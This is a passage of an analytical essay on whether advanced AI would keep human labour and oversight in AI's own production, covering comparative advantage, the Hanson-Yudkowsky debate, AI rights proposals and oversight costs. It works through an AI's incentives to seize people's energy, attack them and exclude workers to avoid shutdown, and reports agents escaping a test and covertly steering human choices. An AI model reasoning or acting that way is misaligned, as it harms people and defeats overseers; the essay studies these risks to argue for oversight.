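So far, a company or other human employer has decided how to use the machines. An AI that pursued its own goals and controlled the chips it ran on would have more options. It could buy human help, do without it, or take the energy, land and chips that people use. Comparative advantage is relevant to the choice between buying help and doing without it, but it gives the AI no reason to respect anyone's property.

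### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-sufficiency

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI project would improve itself mostly alone or by trading with the wider economy. The book collects an online exchange from 2008. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for extremely fast self-improvement.

Hanson begins by imagining a company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for making better tools. It sells very little and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones, but the team never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks it fell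 short because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart controlled too little of the process, since his team could not improve the chips or the electricity supply it depended on. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive adds only 0.5% to its progress. A project that produced its own chips and electricity could apply each improvement to both. Yudkowsky's example is a factory that builds things, including copies of itself, out of individual atoms. He guesses that nobody could take over the world by sending a modern computer back to 1950, because the computer industry relies on chip factories, but that someone with an atomic factory and a library of designs might.

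Hanson replied with passages from *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), in which he argues that the worldwide division of labour made people rich and that they will not soon give it up. He points out that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, yet few people are interested in building one in either place. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

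Yudkowsky answered that an ordinary computer does most of its own calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending information is very cheap. He also argued, in line with the speed formula, that automating one step brings little benefit while people control the others. Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase but did not think it had to lead to self-sufficiency, because different groups could each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another.

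Given that reply, Hanson could be right about trade even if people have no part in it. AIs that specialised and traded among themselves would get most of the benefits of a division of labour. Yudkowsky expected people to be left out even if AIs shared most of their improvements. He notes that by Ricardo's reasoning nobody should be unemployed, but that people are unemployed anyway because of taxes, legal barriers and, above all, lack of trust. Someone has to train and supervise an unreliable worker and check the results. In one of his scenarios, machines think ten thousand times as fast as people, so a year of human thought takes them about an hour. Explaining an idea to a person would then be extremely slow for them, and the person's answer would probably be wrong.

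Yudkowsky also thought AIs would find it hard to trade improvements with each other because their designs differed so much. Language models have made this easier. They exchange results in ordinary language, and many developers build on models that others have released.

### When self-improvement stays private

Hoffman points out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that an AI would improve itself in private only if that were the fastest route. If it could improve faster by selling its work and buying what it needed, its progress would depend on that of the wider economy.

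In Hoffman's model, an AI's ability depends on software S, which it writes for itself, and hardware H, which it has to buy. It can spend its effort on improving the software or on earning money for hardware. If its ability increases with SᵅHᵝ, it improves fastest when the share of effort it spends on software is

α/(α + β).

Suppose both exponents are one, and the AI starts with one unit each of software and hardware. It has 100 units of effort, each of which adds one unit of either. If it works only on software, S times H is 101 × 1, or 101. If it divides its effort equally, the product is 51 × 51, or 2,601. If α were three times β, it would spend about three-quarters of its effort on software. An AI that could borrow enough money for hardware would spend all its effort on software.

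The model assumes that the AI cannot make its own hardware, but whether it could was a large part of what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. The model also doesn't specify who makes the hardware. An AI could trade with people without using any of their labour, for example by earning money from human customers and spending it on chips from a factory that people own but where only machines work.

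### Hamburgers and cat videos

An AI that gains from trading with people might gain more by robbing them. The post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with a person and an AI who can each use energy to make hamburgers or cat videos.

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
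| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is far more efficient at making both hamburgers and videos, but the person gives up fewer hamburgers to make a video than the AI does. Suppose the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. Both gain, because the person uses 10,000 joules to get hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 to make, and the AI uses 10 joules to get a video that would have taken it 20.

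But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person used to make one. By trading, it saves only enough energy to make half a video. The next table shows what happens if the AI becomes more or less efficient at both tasks and a video still trades for two hamburgers.

| AI's efficiency relative to the example | Gain from one trade | Gain from taking the person's energy |
|---|---|---|
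| One thousandth | 0.5 videos | 0.5 videos |
| The same | 0.5 videos | 500 videos |
| 10 times | 0.5 videos | 5,000 videos |
| 100 times | 0.5 videos | 50,000 videos |

As in Hendrickson's example, if the AI improves equally at both tasks, the person's work remains as valuable as before, measured in output. But the energy the person uses becomes more valuable to the AI in proportion to the AI's efficiency. Comparative advantage therefore still makes trade worthwhile, but the AI has more reason to seize that energy as its absolute advantage grows.

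*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* also estimates what odds the AI would accept. If the person can make a hundred videos a day and the world lasts one day, the AI could make 50,000 videos with the energy at stake. The post concludes that the AI would try to take it even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. At those odds it gains one video on average, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the AI loses less than one video's worth of resources by making it. If the AI also lost the day's trade, worth 50 videos, it would need better than one chance in a thousand. If people might switch it off after a failed attempt, it would need better odds still. A longer future makes both trade and seizure more valuable, so it encourages an attack mainly by making the one-off losses from fighting less important.

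Nations seldom reason this way. The post explains that few nations are better than another at everything, and fewer still by such a margin. Much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, and an invader has to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Governments also fear damage at home and need their own public's support.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky assigned numbers to a similar choice, giving an AI 10 units of value if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over. Hanson objected to framing new technology as a total war. He argued that any big invention produces winners and losers, and that groups that expect a total war can cause one by preparing for it.

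### What Ricardo's traders could refuse

In Ricardo's example, either country can refuse to trade, so neither accepts terms that leave it worse off. The post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that this protection depends on self-ownership. It imagines that a dictator of England conquers Portugal. He would still do best to have the English make cloth and the Portuguese make wine, which would save the labour of 30 men, just as trade did. But the Portuguese would receive only what he chose to give them. Before the conquest they could have refused to trade and lived on what they produced, but now they would be killed if they disobeyed him.

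Horses were in the same position, because they never agreed to work for their owners and could not leave. Yudkowsky observed that Ricardo's principle does not promise that horses will escape the glue factory once cars arrive. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees but says that the principle never applied to horses, so it did not fail. The paper adds that, in his example of Europeans in the Americas, the Europeans could have become richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but might have become richer still by taking it.

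A conqueror can also take both the land and the labour. An AI that had seized everything people owned could still use them to test chips or lay cable. Comparative advantage would help it decide which jobs to give them, but they would have no power to bargain over pay. An AI could therefore use human labour in its own production without trading with people, and it could also trade with them for things other than labour.

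### Chips or energy

Whether the AI would want to keep its workers depends on which resource it is short of. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many, so it always has a use for more computing time. It could control robots to maintain its servers, but that would take computing time away from the search. It might do better to hire people and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

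The argument for trade works only if the AI is short of chips rather than something people also need. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI limited by energy would do maintenance work itself and have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply, leaving people to starve.

An AI that controlled everything would count people's upkeep as a cost. Let u be the computing time that it could get from the resources a person uses for each hour worked. As before, H/A is the AI time that an hour of human work replaces, and x is the interaction cost. The AI gains by keeping the person when

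H/A − x > u.

Suppose supporting a person takes 50 kilowatt-hours a day, the person works ten hours a day, and running one copy of the AI takes a kilowatt. Each hour of human work then requires 5 kilowatt-hours, enough for five instance-hours. The tester in the design-and-test example frees half an instance-hour per hour of work, so an AI that is short of energy loses 4.5 instance-hours for every hour it keeps the tester. If the AI has spare energy but no spare chips, u is zero, and it gains from keeping the tester as long as interacting with them uses less than half an instance-hour per hour of work.

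Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve an energy shortage, for example by inventing fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips. But it would have just as much reason to solve the chip shortage. More chips and data centres take more land and energy, so over time the AI is likely to run short of something people need too.

### Law and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein also consider whether the law could make trade the better choice. Companies currently own their AI systems and have good reason to switch off or reprogram one whose goals differ from theirs. An AI that expects this has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs.

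| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A contract not to attack would not solve this, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract. AIs also could not rely on a promise not to switch them off, because keeping it would require people to give something up, and they might later break it.

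One proposal would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could then enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 exchanges give each side more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking.

At one exchange a day, trade would have to last more than four and a half years. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose trade has a fixed chance d of ending after each exchange, perhaps because the AI no longer needs people. Trade is then worth 3/d on average, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%, or about 20% a year with daily exchanges. An AI that expected robots to replace human workers within a year or two would therefore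 gain more by attacking.

Fear of attack can also prevent trade even when trade is worth more than a successful attack. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side in total, a side does better by attacking only if it thinks the other side is more than 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth 5,100, that threshold falls to 9%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this too, by showing an AI that people intend to trade.

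In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer to divide everything peacefully. But if the AI had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect about 79% and people less than 1%. Both sides would still gain by settling, though people might have to accept a settlement of about 1%. To make an AI lose more by attacking, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if it attacked.

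They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them shares to trade. But these findings are about people with similar abilities, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would act if it could use its partner's resources 500 times as efficiently.

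Salib and Goldstein accept that no agreement would hold with an AI so powerful that it faced no limits or could attack without losing anything. For less powerful AIs, they argue that greater capability generally increases the gains from trade because the AI's time is more valuable. This is true if the AI improves mostly at the task it values most. If it improves equally at everything, as in the hamburger example, trade is worth the same to it as before, while seizure is worth more.

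For the same reason, they would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves freely, and they suggest a legal duty for AIs not to improve themselves without human oversight. Under such a law, people would keep a role in AI's own production as supervisors because of the danger of unsupervised improvement, even if machines could supervise more cheaply.

### Whether an AI would build its successor

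Good assumed that an ultraintelligent machine would design better ones. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs would have reason not to, because a more capable successor could threaten them the way advanced AI threatens people.

Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips. It earns its rewards by bending metal, and comes to value bending metal for its own sake. It then builds a more capable successor and trains it on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but it uses up metal that the original AI wanted to bend, and it may destroy the original to prevent interference. Researchers saw a similar pursuit of means for their own sake in a small experiment. They rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, and when they later gave it more keys than it needed, it collected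 them all anyway.

The AI cannot simply copy its goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. It could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy would be a competitor. Salib considers faster hardware a less risky improvement, but the AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, and people would be more likely to notice that.

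Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the danger that an improved AI might not share its goals, to improve itself, and to pass its goals on to a successor. Salib expects the abilities to appear in that order, because far more people can understand the danger than can improve an AI, and building a better AI that shares its maker's goals is harder than building any better AI. An AI would therefore see the risk before it could avoid it, and would wait. Salib predicts that progress would pause at roughly the human level if the decision were left to AIs. He also thinks they could cooperate to resist an arms race, although competition between their owners might overcome their reluctance.

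AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the work of building their successors. They do it because they are told to, so this is only weak evidence about what an AI would do if it could choose. But it does show that Salib's argument has little force while companies can direct their systems to do this work.

If AIs refused to help build better AI, the effect on human labour would depend on who was in control. If people were, those who still wanted better AI would have to do the research themselves, with whatever tools did not refuse. Human researchers would again be a bottleneck, and companies would pay them well. But an AI in control would have as much to fear from a successor that people built as from one it built itself, so it would have a reason to stop human AI research too.

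Such an AI might still want people for repairs and construction while robots were scarce. It might prefer human workers to a more capable AI because they would be less of a threat. But a simple robot or a weaker AI would be just as safe. The AI's reason for waiting would also disappear once it learned to build successors that shared its goals. Salib's argument therefore suggests a delay but does not guarantee people a lasting role.

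### Where a motive to exclude people would come from

Comparative advantage never gives an AI a reason to exclude people. An hour of human work saves the AI H/A hours of its own time, an amount that can become very small as the AI improves but cannot become negative. If people needed no briefing, used nothing the AI wanted and posed no danger to it, the AI would always get more done by letting them help.

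A motive to exclude them has to come from the interaction cost, from the resources they use, or from the risk they pose. Let r be the AI time that the AI expects to lose because of that risk for each hour a person works. It then gains by keeping the person when

H/A − x > u + r.

For a large AI, even a tiny risk of being shut down can outweigh what a human worker contributes. A tester who works 2,000 hours a year frees 1,000 instance-hours, or hours of one copy's running time. An AI with a million copies running around the clock uses about 8.8 billion instance-hours a year. If the tester's access to its hardware adds a one-in-a-million chance that people will shut it down for a year, the expected loss is about 8,800 instance-hours, nearly nine times what the tester contributes. The AI could reduce this risk by giving people work away from its hardware. Employing people might even lower its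 overall risk of being shut down, since those who gain from trade have less reason to attack it.

As an AI gets better at everything, it needs less of its own time to replace a person's work, but the food, land and energy that person uses could still run as many copies of the AI as before. Its motive to exclude people can therefore grow even though their comparative advantage never disappears. Yudkowsky concludes that people should build an AI that wants to help them instead of relying on their economic value at all. Such an AI would support people even if their work were worth nothing to it.

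## What competition and human decisions do to the human role

People could lose their role in AI's own production even if no AI had goals of its own. Competing companies choose between people and machines, and governments set the rules for that competition. Their combined decisions could shift work or output from people to machines without anyone intending it.

### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. The only inputs are hardware and electricity. The electricity supply is fixed, and machines last for one round of production, so some of the output has to replace them. Each machine's software has a single setting, h. The machine uses the first h units of its output to make copies of itself, including the software, and the rest becomes consumer goods.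 Owners can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

As an illustration, suppose there are 100 units of electricity and N machines, which together produce 400N/(N + 100) units of output.

| Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

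People get the most from 100 machines when each makes one copy of itself and one unit of consumer goods, so the efficient setting is h = 1. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.1. With the same electricity, each makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of consumer goods. If nothing stops them, their number grows by 10% in each generation while the number of normal machines stays the same.

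Prices can stop faulty machines from spreading if the software is fully transparent. Suppose buyers pay one unit of consumer goods for a normal machine and nothing for a faulty one, meaning one with h above 1. In the example, a unit of electricity also costs one unit of consumer goods. The owner of a normal machine sells one copy and one unit of goods, which pays for the machine and its electricity. The owner of a faulty machine can't sell the copies, and 0.9 units of goods don't cover the electricity, so the owner leaves the machine unplugged and the faulty software dies out.

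Transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If buyers could see the faulty software but still paid full price, the owner would sell 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods and earn as much as everyone else, so the faulty machines would spread.

### When buyers can't fully see the software

If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, so software that makes more copies becomes more common. The last row of the table shows the only stable equilibrium. Each of the 300 machines gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one copy. No software can make more than one copy with that, so none can outgrow the rest. People consume nothing, although they still own the machines and the electricity.

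The more surprising result concerns buyers who can see almost everything. Ely and Szentes assume that buyers get a slightly inaccurate report of how many copies a machine's maker produced. Even if buyers scrap every machine whose report is outside the normal range, the faulty machines multiply in each generation by

h × (chance that the report looks normal).

Suppose reports can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, and large errors are rarer than small ones.

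| Copies each faulty machine makes | Chance that buyers notice | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | about zero |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |
| 1.10 | 50% | −45% |

Buyers eliminate the worst machines, but the slightly faulty ones spread. Halving the number of extra copies halves a machine's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough fault can always spread. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make only machines, however accurate the reports are.

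The theorem identifies the stable equilibrium but not how long the economy takes to reach it. In the example, machines that make 1.01 copies need about 140 generations to double their share. If the reports were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading fault would need about 14,000 generations. The proof also assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching a machine that makes 1.01 copies, which would be enough to make such machines die out.

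Real companies can also retrain a faulty system or replace its software, which nobody in the model can do. They would have good reason to, because owners in the machine-only economy earn nothing. The model is most relevant to faults too small to notice, such as an AI training its successors to spend slightly too much compute on further training.

### What human labour would change

Human labour is not an input in this model. People are only owners and consumers, and Ely and Szentes describe the machines as helping people rather than competing with them. The result is therefore about output no longer reaching people, and it does not show that people lose their work.

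If making machines required human labour, consumption could not fall to zero, because the workers would have to eat. If labour was useful but not essential, the outcome would depend on whether a worker added more than they consumed. Suppose a worker adds 0.3 units to a machine's output and consumes 0.2. Software that employs the worker can then make 0.1 more copies than software that doesn't, so it spreads. If the worker consumes 0.4 units, the software that doesn't employ people spreads instead.

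Competition can have the same effect as an AI with its own goals comparing a person's work with their upkeep, even if nobody makes that comparison. Software that uses resources to make the most copies of itself becomes common. People could keep their jobs under these conditions and still receive little more than their upkeep, because a machine that gave them more of its output would make fewer copies.

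### Rivalry between AI companies

AI companies inspect and change their systems all the time, but the companies themselves face a similar pressure, because one that removes slow human steps can get ahead of the others. Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of AI research to machines "Handoff". They expect companies to let machines do the work first, then review it, then make the decisions.

Each task a company hands to AI makes handing over the next more attractive. When agents write most of the code, people can't read it as fast as it arrives, so the company lets AI review it too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude now checks proposed changes to the company's code. These checks save a lot of human work, but Anthropic found that they would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

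When experiments cost little to run, people spend more of their time choosing between them. In an Anthropic project in April 2026, Claude agents investigated whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the performance gap they closed between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% with about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

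Under the speed formula, removing the last human steps speeds up research the most, so the pressure to remove them is greatest when only they remain. AI companies also expect an early lead to last once their models help build the next ones.

This argument is stronger for frequent approvals than for rare decisions. If executives spend a day deciding whether to begin a three-month training run, letting an AI decide would save about 1% of the time, but a wrong decision could waste the whole run. A company therefore has a much better reason to stop requiring human approval for each experiment than to let an AI decide what to train.

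People who worry about the AI race may still feel they have to take part in it. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist says the company focuses on self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly accelerating this research may not be the right choice for researchers collectively. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the essay's argument circular because Pachocki's best reason for building smarter models quickly is defence against other AI.

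### What people still decide

People at AI companies still make the most important decisions, and they have sometimes chosen to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, after its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Companies and their critics disagree about how long this will last. Pistillo and colleagues say that AI companies expect to complete Handoff, with no people involved, in 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes the company as calling full automation "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", and as saying that people's long-term role will include "deciding what is worth doing". Anthropic is less definite. It describes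 research taste and judgement as people's comparative advantage "for now" and thinks AI may learn these too.

A person can approve a decision without really making it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents advised people while secretly favouring one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. A company could report that people authorise every training run even if those people nearly always accept what an AI proposes.

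It is also unclear which decisions companies intend to reserve for people. Anthropic is considering human approval for some decisions but has not said which. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of these decisions and to test approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones. American airports test their staff in a similar way, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

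### When a human check is worth the delay

Comparative advantage concerns labour that adds output. A tester who frees half an instance-hour helps the company make more improvements, but a manager who approves a training run adds nothing to output and may delay it. The manager is useful only for preventing mistakes. A company gains by asking for approval when

chance of a bad decision × share of bad decisions people catch × loss from each > cost of waiting and pay.

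Suppose a data centre that could run 10,000 copies of an AI at $10 an hour each stands idle for a day while it waits for approval. The delay costs $2.4 million. Suppose also that one decision in a hundred is bad and does $1 billion of damage.

| Situation | Expected loss avoided by the company | Cost of the delay | Does the company gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People catch half of bad decisions | $5 million | $2.4 million | yes |
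| People catch only 14% | $1.4 million | $2.4 million | no |
| People catch half, but the public bears 90% of the damage | $0.5 million | $2.4 million | no |
| People catch half, but each day lost to rivals costs a further $4 million | $5 million | $6.4 million | no |
| People catch half, and rivals have to wait too | $5 million | $2.4 million | yes |

In the third and fourth rows, the company does best by dropping a check that society as a whole would benefit from keeping. Better AI can also change the result in either direction, because it makes bad decisions rarer and idle hardware more valuable, but may make the remaining mistakes more harmful.

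The comparison is between a human check and no check, but an AI could also do the check. An AI reviewer would cause less delay, so waiting for a person is worthwhile only if they catch mistakes that the AI reviewer misses. They might, because an AI reviewer can miss the same mistakes as the agent it checks, or collude with it. Nobody has published a test of how often human reviewers catch what AI reviewers miss.

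People can check agents' work afterwards without making the agents wait. Pistillo and colleagues' figures imply that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Reading one in a hundred, at ten minutes each, would take about 2,100 to 4,200 full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, they would cost $5 million to $10 million a week, around 1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. Companies could therefore afford far more human oversight than they have, without slowing research.

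Later review can't undo everything, however, and fast agents can do a lot of harm in a few hours. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### Preferences and moral reasons

Some reasons to employ people don't depend on how well they work. Buyers may want a chair because a person made it, and spectators may prefer human athletes because they admire human achievement. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel sympathy, not just recognise distress. Such preferences can keep people employed even when machines do better work, but few of those jobs would be in AI's own production.

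The people who do the work may have preferences too. One Anthropic employee regrets that people now ask Claude for small favours they used to ask of colleagues, and calls each request "a lost bid for human collaboration". A company could let its researchers keep the parts of the job they enjoy, but those parts would limit the speed of its research, and a rival that automated them could overtake it. Preferences can also weaken as the cost of satisfying them rises, or change if people come to admire what machines make.

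Moral reasons may last longer. Many people think that a human should decide whether to fire a weapon or send someone to prison, and they could take the same view of releasing a powerful AI. If they think so because people make better decisions, that reason disappears once machines decide better. Their reason would remain if they think that someone must be answerable for the decision, or that people have a right to govern what shapes their future.

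But one accountable person may be enough to satisfy this requirement, however many machines do the preparation. The belief that people ought to make AI safe doesn't keep much research work for humans either. OpenAI says its automated researcher could also do safety research.

### Francois on directing machines

The economist Patrick Francois expects much more work to remain. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2019), he imagines machines that are better at everything, including designing their successors, and assumes that people can stop any machine that goes wrong. He argues that people would still have to direct the machines, because what a society wants keeps changing.

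Suppose that in 2035 people program the machines to maximise human welfare. By 2050, people may have learned more about animal minds and want to give animals as much weight as themselves. Someone then has to find out what the machines have been doing, explain it to the public, establish what people now want and change the machines' instructions. Machines can help, but Francois thinks they can't do this alone, since they are still following the instructions that people may want to replace. He also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can combine everyone's preferences into one ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Society therefore has no fixed objective to program into the machines.

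This explains why people would need to be consulted, but not why they would need to do most of the work. Machines could summarise their own activities, interview every citizen and draft the options. Arrow's theorem creates the same difficulty whether people or machines count the votes. The best reason to employ people for the intermediate steps is that a machine with outdated instructions might give a misleading account of what it was doing. A separate machine might check it independently, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the second machine.

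The amount of human work also depends on politics. Francois expects the most work in inclusive societies, where many people take part in decisions. If 250 million adults each spent an hour a month on these decisions, their time would equal 1.5 million full-time jobs, though most of the work would probably be unpaid. A small ruling group could direct the machines with far fewer people.

Francois warns that the machines' owners may resist sharing power or income. Once machines do all the inventing, taxing their owners to share the income no longer discourages innovation or slows growth. But countries that became leaders in AI by protecting private wealth may find such taxes especially hard to accept. Competition between countries is another obstacle, because a country that stops to consult its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't.

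### Rules that bind every company

A rule that binds every company can remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom" on safety and calls for companies to slow down together. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company and check that it keeps its commitments. Some coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

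*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of such improvement a year, compared with four to six for a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each round took six months, neither wait would matter much. If AI completed a round in a week, a 90-day wait would make each round take about 14 times as long.

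A compulsory wait before a new model is used doesn't require a company to employ anyone, but it makes human work more practical, because people can test and study the model during those weeks without delaying its use further, just as they can work alongside a long training run. A law that only requires a person's signature would create very little work and might not improve decisions, since people tend to accept what an AI recommends.

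Amodei also believes that companies can improve one another's behaviour without a law. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, he says, the practice attracts good employees, and rivals copy it to compete for them. This "race to the top" could make human oversight an advantage in hiring, but the process works only for practices that employees or customers can see and care about.

Critics doubt that the companies should decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A statement from the Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), accuses the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. These criticisms are stronger arguments for outside enforcement than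 against a speed limit.

A pause in AI development would be hard to enforce. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company or country that secretly continued could gain the lead. It also argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who was ahead. Keeping people in research for reasons other than output raises the same problem. One company can do this as long as it can tolerate some loss of speed, but a lasting role for people would require its rivals to accept the same delay and some way to check that they had.
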